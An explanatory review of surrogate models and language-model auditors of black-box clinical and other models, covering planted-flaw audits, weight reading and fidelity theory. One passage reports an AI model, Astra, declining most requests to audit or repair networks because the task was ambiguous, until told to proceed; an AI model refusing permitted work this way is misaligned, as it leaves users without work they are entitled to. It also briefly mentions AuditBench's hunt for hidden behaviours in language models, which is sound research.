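Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had a language model explain its own answers. A language model can also query a different model and write a surrogate of it. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) tried this on more than 2,000 small functions with known definitions, such as a rule that returns a country's capital except for countries in Asia. Their best agent, which chose its own inputs, still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it missed local details like that exception.

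In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o gained little from seeing more than ten random examples of a black box's behaviour. It did better when it could choose its own queries than when it was given the same queries and answers as ready-made data, so the benefit came partly from testing its own guesses.

Both earlier studies used language models far weaker than current ones. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write surrogates of stroke prediction models trained on data from real patients.

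### Thirty-two models and 24 planted flaws

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. Each record has 25 inputs, including age, blood pressure and symptoms. Liu and Yang trained models on the 11,749 patients who enrolled first and kept the other 7,686 for testing. They predicted two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months.

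For each outcome they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (an additive model with a few interactions, like those in the COMPAS audit), an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. All eight models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.789 to 0.794. The researchers then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy:

- **Subgroup:** The log-odds are 1 too low for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. A risk of 50% becomes 27%.
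- **Reversal:** An established risk factor has the opposite effect. With *x*_ref for the same patient without the factor, the flawed model returns *f*(*x*) − 2[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*_ref)]. If drowsiness raises the log-odds by 0.8 in the original, it lowers them by 0.8 in the copy.
- **Step:** The log-odds jump up or down by 1 at an arbitrary cut point, such as an age of 69.

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. Its only tool ran Python code that could query the model for its log-odds on any made-up patients. Astra had no patient records and could not see the model's internals. The prompt named the kind of model, the outcome and the inputs, and asked for a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. It did not mention planted flaws.

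Liu and Yang set the judging rules before training any model and had a program apply them. They amended seven points of the plan before the first audit. One amendment was important because the tool's error messages had exposed the code that added the flaws. After the audits, they read every tool call and found that in the query-only runs Astra had never tried to look inside the tool.

### The form of the surrogate

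Each surrogate had to be a formula for the log-odds with three types of term:

$$g(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i x_i+\sum_k\gamma_k\max(x_{i_k}-c_k,\,0)+\sum_{i<j}\theta_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

The first sum contains ordinary linear terms. The second contains hinges, which are zero up to a cut point *c* and then change in a straight line. The third contains products of two inputs. A very small surrogate, with invented numbers, might be

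−4.5 + 0.04 × age + 0.05 × max(age − 75, 0) + 0.8 × drowsy + 1.0 × severe − 0.3 × drowsy × severe

where "drowsy" and "severe" are 1 if they apply and 0 otherwise. For a drowsy 80-year-old with a severe stroke, the terms are −4.5 + 3.2 + 0.25 + 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.45, which is a risk of 61%.

Two hinges can make a step. If ages are whole numbers, max(age − 69, 0) − max(age − 70, 0) is 0 up to age 69 and 1 from age 70. Because each step takes two hinges, a tree ensemble made of many small steps needs many terms. A subgroup defined by three conditions cannot be represented exactly, because each product has only two inputs.

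### Fidelity, size and cost

Liu and Yang measured fidelity on the later patients and compared Astra's surrogates with an analyst's. The analyst fitted a surrogate by least squares, using smooth curves for age, blood pressure and hours since the stroke, linear terms for the other inputs, and two interactions chosen in advance. In the table, "error" is the average absolute difference in log-odds between the surrogate and the black box.

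| Black box | R², Astra | R², analyst | Error, Astra | Error, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

Astra's surrogates left 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 4.1% for the analyst's, but they were three times as long. They had a median of 128 terms and a maximum of 347, while the analyst's had 42. The neural networks were the hardest to imitate. An error of 0.269 is about seven percentage points for a patient whose risk is near 50%.

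Each surrogate had an advantage in this comparison. The analyst's learned from the real training patients, while Astra had only patients it made up. But the analyst's formula had a fixed form, with no terms that could reproduce a planted step or subgroup exactly. A fairer comparison would be with a program that could choose 128 terms of the same three types.

A formula of 128 terms is also hard to call readable, since Bastani and colleagues saw people struggle with trees of more than 32 leaves. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could not understand such a formula at a glance, and they describe it as something to test rather than to read.

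An audit took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls, and the longest took 32 minutes. Liu and Yang don't report the price or the number of queries, which was probably much higher than the number of calls because one call can score a large batch of made-up patients.

### Shorter surrogates written as programs

Liu and Yang did not test how much fidelity a shorter formula would lose. In *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a similar trade-off for neural networks that plan routes by repeatedly picking the next stop. GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 each wrote and tuned a single program to imitate these networks.

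On routes without load limits, these programs picked the same stop as the network 84% to 86% of the time, about as often as a decision tree did. Going to the nearest unvisited stop matched about 83% of the choices in the good routes that Duan and colleagues analysed, so this level of agreement is less impressive than it would otherwise be. On routes for vehicles with limited capacity, the programs matched the network only 64% to 69% of the time.

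The proposed method keeps a bank of programs, and a small neural network sets each program's weight at each step. A language model rewrites programs that disagree with the black box and adds new ones for steps where every program fails. The method also drops programs that have become redundant. Agreement with the black box rose to 94–95% without load limits and 85–87% with them.

For one network on routes with 100 stops, Duan and colleagues cut the bank from 537 statements of code to 51. The routes were then 0.58% worse than the black box's, up from 0.03%. This suggests that much of the code wasn't needed to plan good routes, though two planners can make different choices and still produce equally short routes. The neural network that weights the programs remains unreadable.

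### Finding the planted flaws

In the stroke audit, a reported subgroup counted as correct if Astra gave a departure of −0.5 or lower and the Jaccard index between the subgroup's patients and those in the planted subgroup was at least 0.5. For a reversal, Astra had to name the right factor. For a step, it had to name the right input and direction and place the cut close to the planted one.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs count as only 24 independent cases, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the flaw was the first problem listed.

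All three failures were on one logistic regression, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. The original effect was 0.29, the smallest of the eight they reversed, and the others were between 0.44 and 1.75. The study therefore shows that Astra can find large flaws but provides little evidence about small ones.

### Why most reported problems failed the check

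Astra reported 1,132 problems, far more than the researchers had planted. It reported more per run for clean models (17.3 on average) than for flawed ones (10.0). Most of the reported problems were in the two kinds of model built from steps. Astra reported an average of 1.5 problems per run for logistic regressions and 22.5 for explainable boosting machines.

A program checked each report by querying the audited model. A step passed if the average prediction jumped by at least 0.25 at the reported cut point, and a subgroup passed if its log-odds differed by at least 0.25 from what the patients' other inputs implied. A reversal passed if the factor's average effect had the wrong sign. The program could not check 43 reports because they concerned factors whose true direction is not established. Of the other 1,089 reports, 60% (655) failed, though Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

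They then sorted the failures into three groups:

| Reported problem | Total | Uncheckable | Passed | Present but small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 0 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 156 | 43 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 0 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,132 | 43 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

The largest group consists almost entirely of small steps in the tree ensembles and boosting machines. Astra measured these steps roughly correctly, but their median size was 0.15, enough to move a risk from 50% to about 54%, and one in eight was below 0.05. Reports of such small steps are of little use to a clinician. Liu and Yang chose the groups after seeing the results and set no minimum size for a "small" problem, so Astra looks better in the table than under the original rule.

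The reports of wrong directions were much less reliable than the total suggests. At least 21 of the 22 that passed were planted reversals, one from each run that found one. Of the remaining 92 checkable reports, at most one passed. Among the failed reports, 29 were true for at least 5% of patients, so Astra may have tested a factor on one made-up patient and generalized from the result.

The order of the list helps only if the model has a serious flaw. Astra reported problems in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models. The top problem on the list passed the check in six runs, and in 11 the researchers could not find it in the model. A user can't tell from the list alone whether a model has a serious flaw, but they can run the same check, because it needs only queries and no patient outcomes. Liu and Yang recommend that a program do this before a person reads the reports.

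### Unexpected relationships in later patients

Astra also listed relationships in the clean models that a doctor would not expect, such as two symptoms that together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Liu and Yang tested 601 of them on the later patients. A relationship held if a regression on all 25 inputs gave it the stated sign and a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

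For comparison, they tested the strongest candidates from an ordinary regression scan of the training data, the strongest interactions in the models, and random pairs of inputs. They also repeated the test on relationships that had already passed it in the training data.

| Source | Held, all proposals | Held, after the training check |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
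| Strongest interactions | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The scan had a higher rate among all proposals partly because its list was shorter and contained only its best candidates. After the training check, the two methods did about equally well. When Liu and Yang counted each relationship once per outcome, 19 of Astra's held, and the scan had also found 16 of those. Astra's other proposals may still describe the models correctly, because a faithful surrogate of a model that has learned noise reproduces the noise.

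Astra had also estimated how likely each relationship was to hold. These estimates had an AUC of 0.66, which is better than guessing but too weak to replace testing the relationships on data.

### Comparing the audit with a script

Liu and Yang also wrote an audit script that used only queries and no language model. It searched for subgroups defined by up to three conditions, looked for the largest step in each continuous input, and checked the direction of every factor on a list of established risk factors. The script found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check.

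The script's lack of failures is not evidence of better judgement. Its reports were almost certain to pass because it used the same measurements as the check, with thresholds at least as strict. It also had the list of risk factors, while Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge.

The detection result is more informative. When people know what kinds of flaw to look for, a language model has no clear advantage over a program that searches for them systematically. Astra did save the work of writing that program, which was not trivial. The researchers had to revise an earlier version after it failed to find any planted subgroup in a trial on simulated outcomes.

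The study can't show whether Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had foreseen, and finding such flaws is the best reason to use a general auditor. Astra was prompted to look for the same three kinds of problem that Liu and Yang had planted (subgroups, wrong directions and steps). A test with a fourth kind, mentioned in neither the prompt nor the script, would better distinguish Astra from the script.

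An earlier experiment gives a little evidence in Astra's favour. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained a network on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, and left many deaths of women farmers over 65 out of the training labels, so the network learned the flaw in training rather than having it added afterwards. Astra identified the group almost perfectly in all six runs with code execution. One script missed the group, and another found it in under a second but set the age limit at 70 instead of 65, so its Jaccard index was only 0.53. The researchers designed the second script knowing what form the flaw took, whereas Astra chose its own search method.

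### Whether access to the weights helps

That experiment was part of a study of whether an auditor needs a model's weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that Astra could tell what a small network did just by reading its weights, and could repair a language model by editing them. Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra relied on reading raw weights in only some of the experiments, and wrote and ran Python programs in others.

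Liu and Yang separated the two. They trained networks with 105 to 38,401 weights on simulated patients and planted either a threshold in one laboratory value, an interaction between two, or nothing. The laboratory values had no medical meaning, so Astra could not guess the answer. Astra either received the weights in the prompt and had no tools, could run code with access to the weights and predictions, or could run code with access to the predictions alone. The table shows the R² of its surrogates for networks with 3,457 weights. The number in brackets is how many of the three runs produced a surrogate that contained the planted relationship at half its strength or more.

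| Planted relationship | Weights, no tools | Code, weights and predictions | Code, predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.48 to 0.88 (3) | 0.96 (3) | 0.96 (3) |
| Interaction | 0.33 to 0.39 (1) | 0.92 (3) | 0.92 (3) |
| None | −0.54 to 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Without tools, Astra did well on networks with 353 weights but could not do the arithmetic for larger ones. When it failed, it worked out how the network behaved near one average patient and extrapolated linearly to all patients, in effect using a local surrogate as a global one. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likewise describes this way of reading weights as local arithmetic combined with prior expectations.

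With code, Astra never missed a planted relationship in 39 runs, even on the largest networks, and it did equally well with and without the weights. The weights also made little difference in the stroke audit, where R² for the two clean neural networks was 0.951 with them and 0.947 without. Astra could query the model in both cases, so these results show only that the weights added little to queries. The weights may still contain useful information.

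The wording of the instructions mattered more. With a one-sentence instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, often because the question had no unique answer. When Liu and Yang then told it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. They used the same instruction in the stroke audit.

Querying a model should be least effective at finding a flaw that affects very few inputs. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) tested this in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, using small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. They planted an error in three of the networks that appeared only when a structure was missing from the plan and the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, about 1% of the possible range. Claude Opus 5.5 found one of the three errors by reading the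 weights and a different one by using at most 150 queries.

Reading the weights revealed what was wrong with all 15 networks that had broader flaws, but so did simple statistics computed from the weights. Healthy networks were harder to assess, and Opus judged only two of five to be healthy when it wasn't forced to answer. Astra also tended to find problems in clean models.

On a much larger scale, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) had an agent look for hidden behaviours in 56 language models. The agent succeeded in 58% of runs with its best black-box tool and in 35.5% with ordinary chat. No tool that used the models' internals did as well as the best black-box ones. However, the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often failed to draw the right conclusion from evidence its tools produced, so a stronger agent might get more out of the internals.

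## What a fidelity score leaves untested

In the stroke audit, Astra's surrogates explained 97.6% of the variance in the black boxes' outputs. The remaining 2.4% may contain exactly what makes the black boxes better than a simpler model, so a surrogate could score high on fidelity and still miss it.

### Missing what makes the model better

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tests this with a very simple surrogate, a linear model *g* fitted to the outputs of a neural network *f*. The "linearity score" is the fidelity of that surrogate, measured as R²:

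$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

A score of 1 means that the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. On medical insurance cost data, the score was 0.92, but the surrogate explained only 67% of the variance in the true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an ordinary linear regression trained directly on the costs.

A surrogate can match a network closely and still lose its advantage over linear regression, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the true costs have a variance of 100, of which 78 follows a linear trend, 9 follows a curve that no linear model can capture, and 13 is noise. A network that learns both the trend and the curve has an R² of 0.87. Its outputs have a variance of 87, and the best linear surrogate reproduces 78 of that, so the surrogate's fidelity is 78/87, or 0.90. But its R² on the true costs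 is 0.78, the same as an ordinary linear regression's, because it captures none of the curve.

This explains why a surrogate might do no better than the regression, but not why Eshbaugh's did worse. If the surrogate is the best linear fit on the test cases, it can fall below the regression only by copying a linear bias in the network, such as estimates that are consistently too high for older people. A drop of 11 points would mean that this bias accounts for most of the network's total error of 13. A well-trained network shouldn't make errors this easy to correct, so the result may be partly due to how this network was trained or how the data were divided.

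Even if the surrogate only has to describe the network, in the example it describes only the part that any regression would have found. A stricter test would subtract the regression's predictions from the outputs of both the network and the surrogate, then measure how much of the network's remaining variation the surrogate reproduces, which in the example is none.

### The same answers for different reasons

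Two models can also agree on their answers while relying on different parts of the input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this for language models. Researchers often can't see inside a closed model, so they study an open one and hope their findings apply to the closed one. The open model isn't a surrogate in the usual sense, because it isn't interpretable and nobody trained it to imitate the closed model.

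Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 the same 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They recorded each model's log-odds for its answer, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed. Suppose two models both give log-odds of 2 on the full prompt, and deleting the third sentence lowers one to 0.5 and the other to 1.9. The models make the same prediction on the full prompt, but only the first relies heavily on that sentence.

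Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the changes. The table gives the median of each over all pairs of models.

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
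| Correct answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

In the first row, the models appear to agree much more on answers than on reasons, but most of that gap disappears in the next two rows, which compare only questions with the same correct answer. Over all questions, any two competent models have correlated log-odds because both lean towards "yes" when "yes" is correct. The last two rows probably overcorrect, because they keep only questions that both models answer correctly, which narrows the range of log-odds and lowers the correlation.

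Attribution fidelity was 0.451, compared with at least 0.913 for repeated measurements and 0.175 for shuffled ones, so it was well short of full agreement. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, fidelity fell to 0.168.

A stand-in can still be useful for some questions. In a third of the test questions, one sentence strongly supported the answer given by Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model. On those questions, Qwen identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple rule based on word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other questions, Qwen's rate was only 47%. The test needs log-probabilities, which the GPT-5 and Claude models don't provide, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave those models out.

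Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a stricter standard for surrogates. A tabular foundation model receives a table in which some rows have labels and predicts the missing labels without any further training. The researchers looked for a simple rule that reproduces each model's predictions, and they accept a rule as faithful if it meets four criteria:

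- **Probabilities:** Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- **Accuracy:** Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
- **Agreement:** Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is at least 0.8. If the two agree on 90% of cases and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.
- **Intervention:** The rule still holds after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the model that the rule mentions.

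For a model called TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote in which each labelled row counts toward its own label, weighted by the attention it receives in the network's layer 9. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's internal representations of the rows in each class and assigns a new row to the nearest average. The first rule met all four criteria on 40 of 49 data sets and the second on 43. A voting rule for a third model, Mitra, fell short because its accuracy was 4.5 points too low.

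The three models are almost equally accurate, at 85% to 86%, but their rules are not interchangeable. Applying the vote to TabICLv2 reduced accuracy by 39.5 points, and applying the class averages to TabPFNv2 reduced it by 33.1. The rules also correctly predicted weaknesses. For example, if TabPFNv2 relies on a vote, changing the labels of the rows that receive the most attention should be especially damaging, and it was.

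The evidence from interventions is less complete than the fourth criterion implies. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention in layer 9 uniform, TabPFNv2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common class. This shows that the model needs that attention, but not that the attention is sufficient. They acknowledge that later parts of the network may contribute when there are many classes.

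These interventions require access to the network's internals, but an auditor who can only query the model can run a similar test by changing one feature of an input and checking whether the surrogate's output changes as much as the black box's. Without such a test, the model's owner can choose a surrogate that makes the model look fairer than it is. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) discusses this risk.

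### Fidelity on which inputs?

The choice of inputs affects more than the score, because it can reverse the explanation. Suppose a black box has one input and returns *x*³ − *x*. If an analyst fits a line to inputs spread evenly between −*r* and *r*, its slope is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x(x^3-x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}=\frac{3r^2}{5}-1$$

For *r* = 0.5, the slope is −0.85 and the fidelity is 0.99. For *r* = 3, the slope is 4.4 and the fidelity is 0.78. Raising *x* lowers the output in the first surrogate and increases it in the second, and each is right on average over its own range.

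In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) observed the same reversal with a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They fitted linear surrogates to random inputs within a given distance of one chosen point. As that distance grew, fidelity fell and one of the two coefficients changed from negative to positive. They fitted 500 surrogates at each distance, so an unlucky sample can't explain the change.

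They call the size of the region "coverage" and treat it as a third objective beside fidelity and complexity. A smaller region usually allows a simpler or more faithful surrogate, but the surrogate then applies to fewer cases. They recommend showing the user how the surrogate changes over a range of distances instead of fixing one region in advance. This is good advice, but a sphere around a point is a crude way to choose plausible inputs when there are many features.

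Even a global score can hide a region where the surrogate fails. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only districts in the middle 80% by income. The linear surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in those districts and in the richest tenth, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. An auditor interested in poor districts would need the fidelity measured in those districts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more general remedy. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate that must answer a stated set of questions about a model, and measures its error as

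$$L_\mu(g)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(f),S_g(q))\big]$$

Here *q* is a question drawn from a distribution μ, *q*(*f*) is the true answer for the black box, *S*_g(*q*) is the surrogate's answer, and *D* measures the difference between them. An ordinary fidelity score covers only questions such as "What is the output for this applicant?" A researcher could add questions such as "How would the output change if the applicant's income rose by 10%?" Two surrogates with the same fidelity score may differ in how accurately they answer these added questions.

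If several surrogates still tie for the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them. It accepts a preference for the simplest surrogate as a legitimate assumption, but points out that several equally simple explanations may remain.

It also recommends repeating the analysis on networks with random weights. In one demonstration, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of an untrained language model. Twenty random networks are enough for a basic test, because the smallest possible *p*-value is then 1/21, or just under 0.05. A faithful surrogate of a random network is still correct, because it describes that network. The comparison matters when someone takes a neat surrogate as evidence of what the black box learned in training.

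### What exact agreement costs

For an ensemble of trees, a surrogate can avoid the problem of choosing inputs by matching the black box on every possible input. The algorithm in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* first collects every threshold that any tree in the ensemble uses. These thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the ensemble gives the same answer everywhere inside a box. The algorithm then finds the shallowest tree for a region *R*, which may contain many boxes, from the shallowest trees for its parts:

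$$\text{depth}(R)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the answer is the same throughout } R\\ \displaystyle\min_{\text{splits}}\big[1+\max(\text{depth}(R_1),\text{depth}(R_2))\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two parts that a split creates. The algorithm stores each result so that it never solves the same region twice, but with ten features and nine thresholds for each, there are 10 billion boxes and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ regions.

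Finding such a tree, or even checking one, is NP-hard. The proof uses a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all *m* clauses in a list, where each clause has a form like "A or B or not C". An ensemble can encode these clauses with one small tree for each, which votes 1 if its clause holds, and *m* − 1 trees that always vote 0. The majority vote is 1 only if all *m* clauses hold, so the ensemble matches a single leaf that always answers 0 exactly when no assignment satisfies them all. A fast way to check equivalence would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and no fast method for 3-SAT is known.

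The next table shows average results for forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The pruned trees omit branches that no training example reaches.

| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Time for the exact tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 | 39.09 s |
| Reoffending | 46.7 | 119.9 | 31.2 | 0.01 s |
| Credit risk | 47.3 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 0.05 s |
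| Pulsars | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 0.01 s |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 | 0.91 s |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 21.5 | 0.37 s |

Computing time was not a serious obstacle for these small forests, though it grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version of the algorithm, which still guarantees an exact match but not the smallest tree, took 0.28 seconds on average and produced about 20% more leaves than necessary. Vidal and Ferry add that NP-hard problems are often solvable in practice, and that solvers for one common class of them have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

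The trees' size is the greater problem. The exact tree for breast cancer has 2,279 leaves, and even the version with the fewest leaves has 890, too many for anyone to read. Most of the leaves describe combinations of features that never occurred in the training data. Pruning makes the trees readable and barely changes their average accuracy (80.3%, compared with 80.4% for the forests), but the pruned trees are no longer guaranteed to match the forests exactly. The paper doesn't report how often they agree.

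### When distillation is cheap

In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) asks how much data and computing time distillation needs in general. The algorithm receives the black box itself and *n* random inputs from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a surrogate that disagrees with the black box on at most a share ε of inputs.

If the readable class can match every black box under consideration as closely as desired, about log(1/δ)/ε inputs are enough. For 99% agreement (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is about 300 inputs, however complicated the models are. But the matching condition is very demanding. When the number of possible inputs is finite, it requires the readable class to contain an exact copy of every black box, which a class of small trees rarely does.

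The builder must then look for the best surrogate in an inadequate class, which can require far more data. Boix-Adserà constructs a case in which coming within one percentage point of the best surrogate takes at least a quarter as many samples as there are possible inputs. Real problems may be much easier than this worst case.

Testing a surrogate on the 300 inputs also doesn't measure how long it takes to find one. Even if a network behaves exactly like a small decision tree, finding that tree with queries alone is NP-hard. Boix-Adserà shows that the network's activations can make the search much easier. Each path from the root of the tree is a combination of conditions. If a linear function of the activations can represent every combination, an algorithm can find the paths one condition at a time and discard combinations that the network doesn't represent. The running time then grows polynomially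 for evenly distributed yes-or-no inputs, but it can still grow exponentially with the depth of the tree for other distributions.

In one experiment, networks with 100 yes-or-no inputs learned random decision trees with up to five levels of tests. At five levels, the extracted trees were right on 97% to 100% of inputs after the algorithm had checked about 540,000 combinations, or 0.02% of those possible. Each network had learned a small tree because its training data came from one, so the result doesn't show that a network trained on loan applications or medical records contains a tree to extract.

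### Replacing the black box

The difficulty of finding a surrogate that is both exact and readable is central to Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that nobody would need the black box if an explanation matched it perfectly, so any explanation must be wrong somewhere, and that if it is wrong for a tenth of cases, people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

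Exact trees are a counterexample to the claim that explanations must be wrong, but they support the practical conclusion, because an owner with a small exact tree could use it instead of the forest. The point about the remaining tenth is too strong for outputs, because anyone who can query the black box can see whether the surrogate agrees with it in a given case. They can't see as easily whether the two agree for the same reason, so the objection is much stronger when applied to reasons.

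Rudin also disputes the claim that interpretable models are less accurate. On tabular data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well, and a readable model helps people find errors in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, performance varied by at most 1% between algorithms when the data was held fixed, but understanding the models and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. This evidence is strong for tabular problems but much weaker for language models, because no readable model could match their ability.

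*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that an interpretable model only approximates the world, just as a surrogate only approximates a black box, and that both are useful if people know where they are inaccurate. But if a bank decides loans with a readable tree, the tree shows the actual reason for each decision, even if it is wrong about who will repay. A surrogate may not, and a rejected applicant needs that reason to challenge the decision.

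The bank may still refuse to use the tree. Rudin recognises that companies profit from keeping models secret and sees policy as the only solution. One proposal would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require companies that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Under either proposal, auditors would still need surrogates to explain black boxes that are already making decisions.
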